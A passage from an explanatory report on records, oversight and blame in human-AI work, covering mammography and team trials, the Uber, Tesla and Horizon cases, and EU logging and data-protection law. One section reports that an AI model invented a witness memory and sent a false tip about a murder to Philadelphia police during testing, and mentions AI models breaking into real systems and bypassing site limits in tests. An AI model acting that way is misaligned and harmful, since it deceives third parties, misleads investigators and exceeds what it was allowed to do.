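5. The radiologists clear the woman or recall her for tests.
6. A biopsy or the regional cancer registry later shows whether she had cancer.

If a cancer went undetected, the auditor could tell whether the AI had scored the scan too low to get a second reader, or whether two radiologists had read and cleared it. The loan desk has no such rule. The officer sees every draft the same way, and the log doesn't record how much attention a file was supposed to get. The bank could borrow all but the last step of the design, sending files with a clear score to one officer and doubtful ones to two.

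The software determined how many radiologists read each scan, but the radiologists decided whom to recall. It flagged the riskiest 1 per cent or so of scans, and the radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the flag was an obvious false alarm. Among the first 490 women flagged, they recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer. They cleared the other 301, which kept false alarms down and is good evidence that they were not just following the software. It does not show that they were right each time, because some of the women they cleared may have developed interval cancers.

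The steps also leave out who first noticed a tumour. Radiologists saw the risk score from the start and switched on the marks only at the end, but the published procedure has no step for recording their opinion in between, so nobody could sort these scans into reliance patterns. ScreenTrustCAD, which also tested AI as a third reader, offers a way round this. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists did not see the AI's results, so their opinions were independent of it. A scan the AI flagged went to a joint meeting even if neither radiologist had picked it. However, a third reader adds to the work, whereas the Swedish arrangement saved nearly half the readings.

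### What the trials compared and recorded

| Study | Tested separately | Record of individual contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble | Person alone | Every prompt and AI response, and transcripts of team conversations |
| Video game | Person alone and AI alone, in solo rounds | Players' and teams' scores |
| Advertising | Neither | Every keystroke, message and edit, with times |
| Mammography | Neither (the comparison was two radiologists) | Score, reading list, assessments and outcome for each scan |

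None of the four studies can establish synergy. Only the video game study tested both parties alone, and its solo rounds had no second team to avoid.

Their results conflict less than they first appear to, because the studies count output differently. Ju and Aral measure output per person, which would make the video game teams a success, since one person and a machine collected about 96 per cent of what two people did. The advertising agents would be a failure by the team measure that Dell'Acqua and colleagues use, because a person and an agent submitted about a quarter fewer advertisements than two people. In all four studies, AI let fewer people do a given amount of work, but whether the total or its quality held up depended on the task. An organisation short of staff and one short of good results could therefore reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same trial.

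Within each task, AI helped people produce ideas and text, but people chose the best idea or image better without it. People also made the final choice in the mammography trial. This suggests reserving people's time for selection, but the evidence comes from models from 2024 or earlier, and none of the trials compared a person's choice with the AI's.

The studies lasted from a few minutes to 20 months, and their length matters because teams adapt. The video game teams recovered within six rounds. In the mammography trial, AI-supported reading found 20 per cent more cancers than standard reading among the first 80,000 women, and 29 per cent more by the end of the trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to use the system and come to trust it, although chance could explain some of the increase. A bank that evaluated a new workflow after a week might measure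 only the initial disruption and miss any later improvement.

Trials can also record contributions without analysing them. The Procter & Gamble researchers kept full transcripts but analysed each pair as a single unit, so the paper does not show who proposed the winning ideas. Ju and Aral had the most detailed log, but they still had to infer how much text the agent wrote. They attributed any sudden change of more than ten characters to the agent, which would include a sentence that a person pasted in. Logging who made each edit would have removed the guesswork. The audit of the X-ray experiments traced contributions far more closely but had no comparison team. Applying that kind of audit to transcripts from a randomised trial would show whether people contribute most in the arrangements that perform best.

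### Planning a team before it starts work

Few organisations can test every possible arrangement, so researchers have also developed ways to choose one without a trial. Interdependence analysis, part of a 2014 method called Coactive Design, examines how far team members need one another for each task, since some tasks suit one party working alone and others need both to act together. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) extended it in *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* to assess how far each party can be trusted with a task in its actual setting, which depends on competence, willingness and outside conditions.

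Applied to the loan desk, the analysis might go like this:

| Task | Agent | Officer | Possible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy income from a typed payslip | Competent | Competent, but finds it tedious | Agent alone, with spot checks |
| Copy income from a handwritten payslip | Often wrong | Competent if she has time | Agent proposes, officer checks against the payslip |
| Make an exception to the cut-off | No authority | Competent and authorised | Officer decides, agent gathers the documents |

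The second row shows why outside conditions belong in the analysis. The arrangement works only if the officer has time to open the payslip, and her quota may not allow it. Someone who filled in the table honestly would notice this before the first wrong letter went out. An auditor could also use the table to see who was supposed to check what, which the bank's logs alone do not show.

Centeio Jorge and colleagues evaluated the method through expert interviews and a focus group that discussed a search and rescue scenario. This can show whether people find the method useful for thinking and talking about a team, but finding out whether it improves team performance would require a trial comparing teams designed this way with teams designed in the usual way.

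A machine could also make such judgements itself during the work. Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, call a machine's trust in its human teammates artificial trust. The machine can use it to decide who gets which task or role. An agent at the bank might detect that one officer sends back most of the drafts that contain wrong incomes while another sends back almost none, and give the handwritten payslips to the first. Artificial trust resembles learning to defer, but takes into account the person's willingness as well as their accuracy.

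People react to being judged. An officer who finds that the agent no longer sends hard files to her may trust it less or stop making an effort, and either would change the reliability the agent was estimating. The agent would also have to keep a running record of each officer's mistakes, which brings the drawbacks of monitoring. The 2024 paper sets out requirements for such a system and proposes a user study on how a machine should take account of people's preferences and explain its allocations. It reports no results, so there is much less evidence for machine trust in people than for the fixed rule that routed the Swedish mammograms.

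## Accident inquiries, court cases and legal duties to keep records

After an accident or a wrongful conviction, investigators have to use whatever records the people and machines involved happened to save, whereas researchers running a trial decide in advance what to record. The party with the most to lose often holds the records that investigators need. Four cases from the United States and Britain show how investigators, juries and judges have coped with these problems.

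### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency, so either could have prevented the collision.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber held and supplied most of the evidence, including the software's classifications and planned actions, and video from a camera facing the operator. Investigators also had the operator's phone records.

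| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" (an unknown object) | |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | |
| 1.5 | Switches to "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | Switches to "bicycle", now fully in the car's path, and holds back from braking | |
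| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gently | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as stationary, or as traffic moving along the next lane, while she was walking across the road.

Uber built in the pause at 1.2 seconds because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. By the time the second ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision, and it was designed not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It alerted the operator when the car was about 12 feet from the woman.

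The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also listed contributing causes: Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Uber had recently cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed the videos that could have shown whether operators were paying attention.

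The board does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. The criminal proceedings covered far fewer of these causes. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of the woman's family within weeks of the crash, so no civil jury decided how to divide the fault.

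Even this detailed record left room for dispute about what the operator was looking at. According to the NTSB, she was streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it, and was looking at work messages on a second phone. If they were right, Uber's working arrangements contributed more to her distraction. The camera recorded the direction of her gaze, which fits either account.

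### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and was reaching for a phone he had dropped. His foot was on the accelerator, which stopped the system from braking for obstacles. He was an ordinary customer, unlike the Tempe operator, and he testified that he had expected the car to help if he made a mistake.

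The dispute over the data lasted for years. Minutes after the crash, the car uploaded a file of sensor and driving data to Tesla's servers and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find the file. An expert for the plaintiffs then recovered data from the car's Autopilot computer that showed the upload, and Tesla located the file. Tesla said that it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything. The plaintiffs used the data to argue that the car had detected what was ahead but had neither braked nor warned the driver.

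In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found that Tesla had sold a defective car and failed to warn of its dangers. It assigned 67 per cent of the fault to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. The jury put the victims' losses at 129 million dollars, so Tesla's share was about 43 million. It added 200 million in punitive damages, meant to punish and deter, for a total of about 243 million. The driver had already settled with the plaintiffs. A party with a third of the fault may therefore have to pay far more than the party with the rest.

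Tesla blamed the driver alone, saying that he was speeding and overriding the system and that no car at the time could have prevented the crash. It said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, so Tesla could then seek relief only from the federal appeals court.

In the theories of responsibility discussed earlier, each share follows from stated assumptions. But the jury gave no reasons for its 67–33 percent split, so nobody can tell how much weight it gave to the missing warning, the name "Autopilot" or the accelerator. Another jury might have divided the fault differently on the same evidence.

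### The Post Office and Horizon

From 1999 the British Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system built and maintained by the company that became Fujitsu, to run its branches. Horizon did not use AI, but it raises the same problem of a person having to answer for a machine's output. Sub-postmasters, who ran the branches, checked their cash and stock against Horizon's figures. Their contracts made them responsible for many kinds of shortfall, so when Horizon showed money missing, they had to cover the shortfall or challenge a system they could not inspect. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases based on Horizon data. The Post Office itself brought many of these cases.

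English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly, but Parliament repealed that rule as an unnecessary burden. The presumption is reasonable if the other side can get evidence of faults, but sub-postmasters mostly couldn't. Fujitsu kept the full transaction data and a log of known errors, and the Post Office had to request the data from it. Sub-postmasters saw only what Horizon displayed about their branches.

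Signing his accounts made matters worse for Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Yorkshire. He had phoned the Post Office's helpline dozens of times about unexplained shortfalls, but in 2007 the High Court treated the signed accounts as binding unless he could prove them wrong. He had no lawyer and could not do so. The court ordered him to pay about 26,000 pounds, and legal costs of more than 300,000 pounds bankrupted him. The loan officer's signature could work against her in the same way if a court took it to mean that she accepted every figure in the letter.

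More than 500 sub-postmasters then sued together, which gave them the money and the legal power to obtain Fujitsu's records. An expert for each side examined the error log and thousands of support tickets. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. It also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, holding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability or disclose what it knew. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute instead of waiting for each person to appeal.

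The presumption itself has been slower to change. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on reform, but this did not alter the law. One difficulty is that making prosecutors prove the reliability of every text message and breath test would slow ordinary trials for little benefit. The ministry therefore suggested treating routine digital evidence differently from the output of specialised systems like Horizon. A group of lawyers and computer scientists had earlier proposed that anyone relying on a computer record should first disclose the system's known errors, changes and audits. Under this proposal, a bank that relied on its agent's log would have to reveal any earlier reports of swapped digits, which an applicant could not have found alone.

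### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026 the Philadelphia police received a false tip about an unsolved murder from Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Writing through a public website, the model made up a memory of seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

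Two organisations held records of this event, but neither knew what it had for more than two months. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, after 72 days, and told the police nine days later. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police were unaware of the tip until the company's notice led them to search the website's records. They found it marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to detectives. The police could not have identified the sender from the text, which read like a message from a cautious witness. Anthropic's records could connect the message to a model and a set of instructions, but only after someone checked them.

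Searching such records is hard because of their volume. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) investigates cases where Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. A fourth, from January 2026, was found only in August because the search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

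No court or independent inquiry has divided the fault for the false tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic said that a group of such actions, including the submission of sensitive forms, had had minimal real-world impact. It said publicly, including in Fortune, that it was changing its training. It also cut off live web access for internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The fault could plausibly lie in the model's behaviour, which the new training addresses, or in the test arrangement, which the loss of web access addresses. Whoever wrote the instructions left a gap, but a longer list of prohibitions might not fix a model that will invent a murder witness.

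### The moral crumple zone

If our loan officer took the blame for a system she barely controlled, she would be what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The term compares her to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that she would be protecting the reputation of the machine and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where early accounts stressed the operators' errors. A light on their control panel had made a valve appear closed, when it indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close.

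Horizon fits the idea best. The sub-postmasters could neither see nor correct the system's errors, and the courts punished them while the Post Office defended the software. Horizon also goes beyond Elish's example of a nuclear accident, which really happened, because some of the shortfalls for which sub-postmasters went to prison had never existed outside the computer.

The description of the operator as a crumple zone only partly fits the Tempe crash. She was the only person the state prosecuted, although Uber had chosen the one-second delay, disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests and left her to watch alone. People are also bad at watching a system that seldom fails, and the NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. But she could have braked at any time, and she chose to stream a show while testing a car on a public road.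 The NTSB avoided both blaming her alone and overlooking her choice by asking what each party could have done differently, and it did not have to decide who deserved punishment.

In *Benavides*, the jury assigned most of the fault to the person nearest to the crash but also held the company responsible. The plaintiffs won this result partly because they recovered the data, and partly because American civil law let the jury name more than one responsible party. In the Philadelphia case there was no operator to blame, and the company was criticized directly. If a junior employee had been required to click "approve" on each of the model's tasks, the press might have written about that employee instead.

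The four cases suggest that the person nearest to a failure is safest from unfair blame when someone outside the organisation can obtain its records. They can't show how common unfair blame is, because people hear about cases that went to court, caused a scandal or led a company to disclose them, while settlements and unnoticed errors leave little public record. They also don't show the total number of occasions when something could have gone wrong. An inquiry can establish that the Tempe software did not retain a pedestrian's earlier positions, but not how often operators caught similar errors on other trips. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts comes closer to providing such a total, but dividing four by that number would not give a useful rate, since most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, without which the model had little opportunity to break into anything.

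### The AI Act's duties on logging and oversight

In each case, an organisation kept the useful records for its own reasons. The European Union's AI Act will require some records for high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it at work. A bank that buys a scoring model is a deployer, and one that builds its own is also a provider.

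| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically records events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring its operation |
| 14 | Provider, and deployer where the provider specifies | Make it possible for people to understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
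| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitor the system; keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The requirements are most specific for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Their logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched and which input led to a match. In general, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, and the log must identify them. Article 12 has no such list for credit scoring, so a bank could comply while recording little about whether its loan officer opened the payslips or what she changed.

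The drafting agent might be exempt from these duties. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people, and a supplier could argue that drafting letters is such a task. In our example, the Act would then require a log for the scoring model but not for the drafting agent, which swapped the digits.

Six months is also short. Anthropic took at least that long to find the January incident, the *Benavides* trial came six years after the crash, and the courts reopened Horizon convictions that were up to two decades old. Six months is the Act's minimum, and providers and deployers must keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose. Banks must keep them as part of the records that financial law already requires. Data-protection law, however, forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary.

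These duties have not yet taken effect. They were due to apply to credit scoring and most other listed uses from 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed in 2026 postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Most systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a bank could keep using an older scoring model for some time without meeting these duties.

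A main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The Act states broad aims, and European standards bodies are supposed to turn them into specifications that engineers can follow. A provider that follows a standard officially recognised by the EU is presumed to comply with the law. The main candidate for logging is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard that reached full draft in 2025. Until the EU recognises such a standard, each provider has to judge for itself which events are relevant, so an auditor comparing two banks may find quite different logs.

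A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping in cars sets a more exact requirement. It requires a recorder that logs when the system is switched on or off, asks the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. An investigator can therefore establish who was in control at a given moment. Such a list of events is easier to write for driving, where control passes between two parties at identifiable moments, than for a loan refusal that a model, an agent and an officer produce together.

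### The SCHUFA ruling

Data-protection law already applies to the loan. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include cases where a contract requires such a decision or the person has explicitly consented to it. In those cases the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

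A bank might be able to avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an officer sign each one. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency described its method in general terms and withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information to banks, which made the decisions.

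The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. The judges also warned that, on SCHUFA's reading, the agency would not have to explain the score because it did not make the decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

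The test depends on what happens in practice, so a bank's log could settle it. Suppose that in a year 1,000 applications fall below the cut-off. If officers approve 5 of them, the score in effect determines the outcome, whatever discretion the bank's manual gives them. If they approve 300 and record their reasons, the bank can argue that the officers make the decisions. The court did not set a threshold, so a bank could not safely assume any particular rate was enough. A high rate also would not show that the officers' exceptions were good ones.

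In February 2025 the same court explained what people can learn about such decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court said that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that thinks this would reveal a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on each side. Unlike the refusal letter, an explanation of this kind would tell our applicant which income the bank had used and what would have happened at 43,000 euros.

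### Whether a person in the loop helps

Both laws rely on people to correct machines, and critics doubt that people will do it. Slosser, Aasa and Olsen, in *Trustworthy AI* (published in 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal), argue that having a human in the loop does not in itself ensure good decisions or even make them more likely. People both follow machines blindly and overrule them wrongly, often without noticing which they are doing. The critics add that Article 14 leaves hard questions open, such as when an output is interpretable and when a person should override it. The final text still leaves those questions largely to providers, deployers and standards bodies.

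In a 2022 review of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, the policy researcher Ben Green argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. Requiring oversight can therefore do harm, he argued, by making a flawed system look safe enough to use. He proposed requiring organisations to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system.

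The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price list several reasons for involving a person besides catching errors, such as giving those affected someone to talk to, slowing a process down and having someone who can answer for the result. A bank that keeps an officer for these reasons should say so, and should not blame her for errors it never equipped her to catch.

A second reply is that critics have mostly shown that badly designed oversight fails. Article 26 requires the human overseer to have authority and support, and an officer with eleven seconds per letter has neither. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and monitored operators' attention in real time. It also changed the software so that the car would brake hard to soften an unavoidable crash. The NTSB judged that the staffing and monitoring changes began to address the failures of oversight. Nobody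 tested those changes in a controlled comparison, but they altered conditions that the investigation had linked to the crash.

Slosser and colleagues would also keep humans involved. They want public bodies to study how their staff and machines work together, and they propose handling cases on parallel tracks, with some blinding. The bank could do this by having officers judge a sample of files before they see the score or the draft, though neither the AI Act nor the GDPR requires it.
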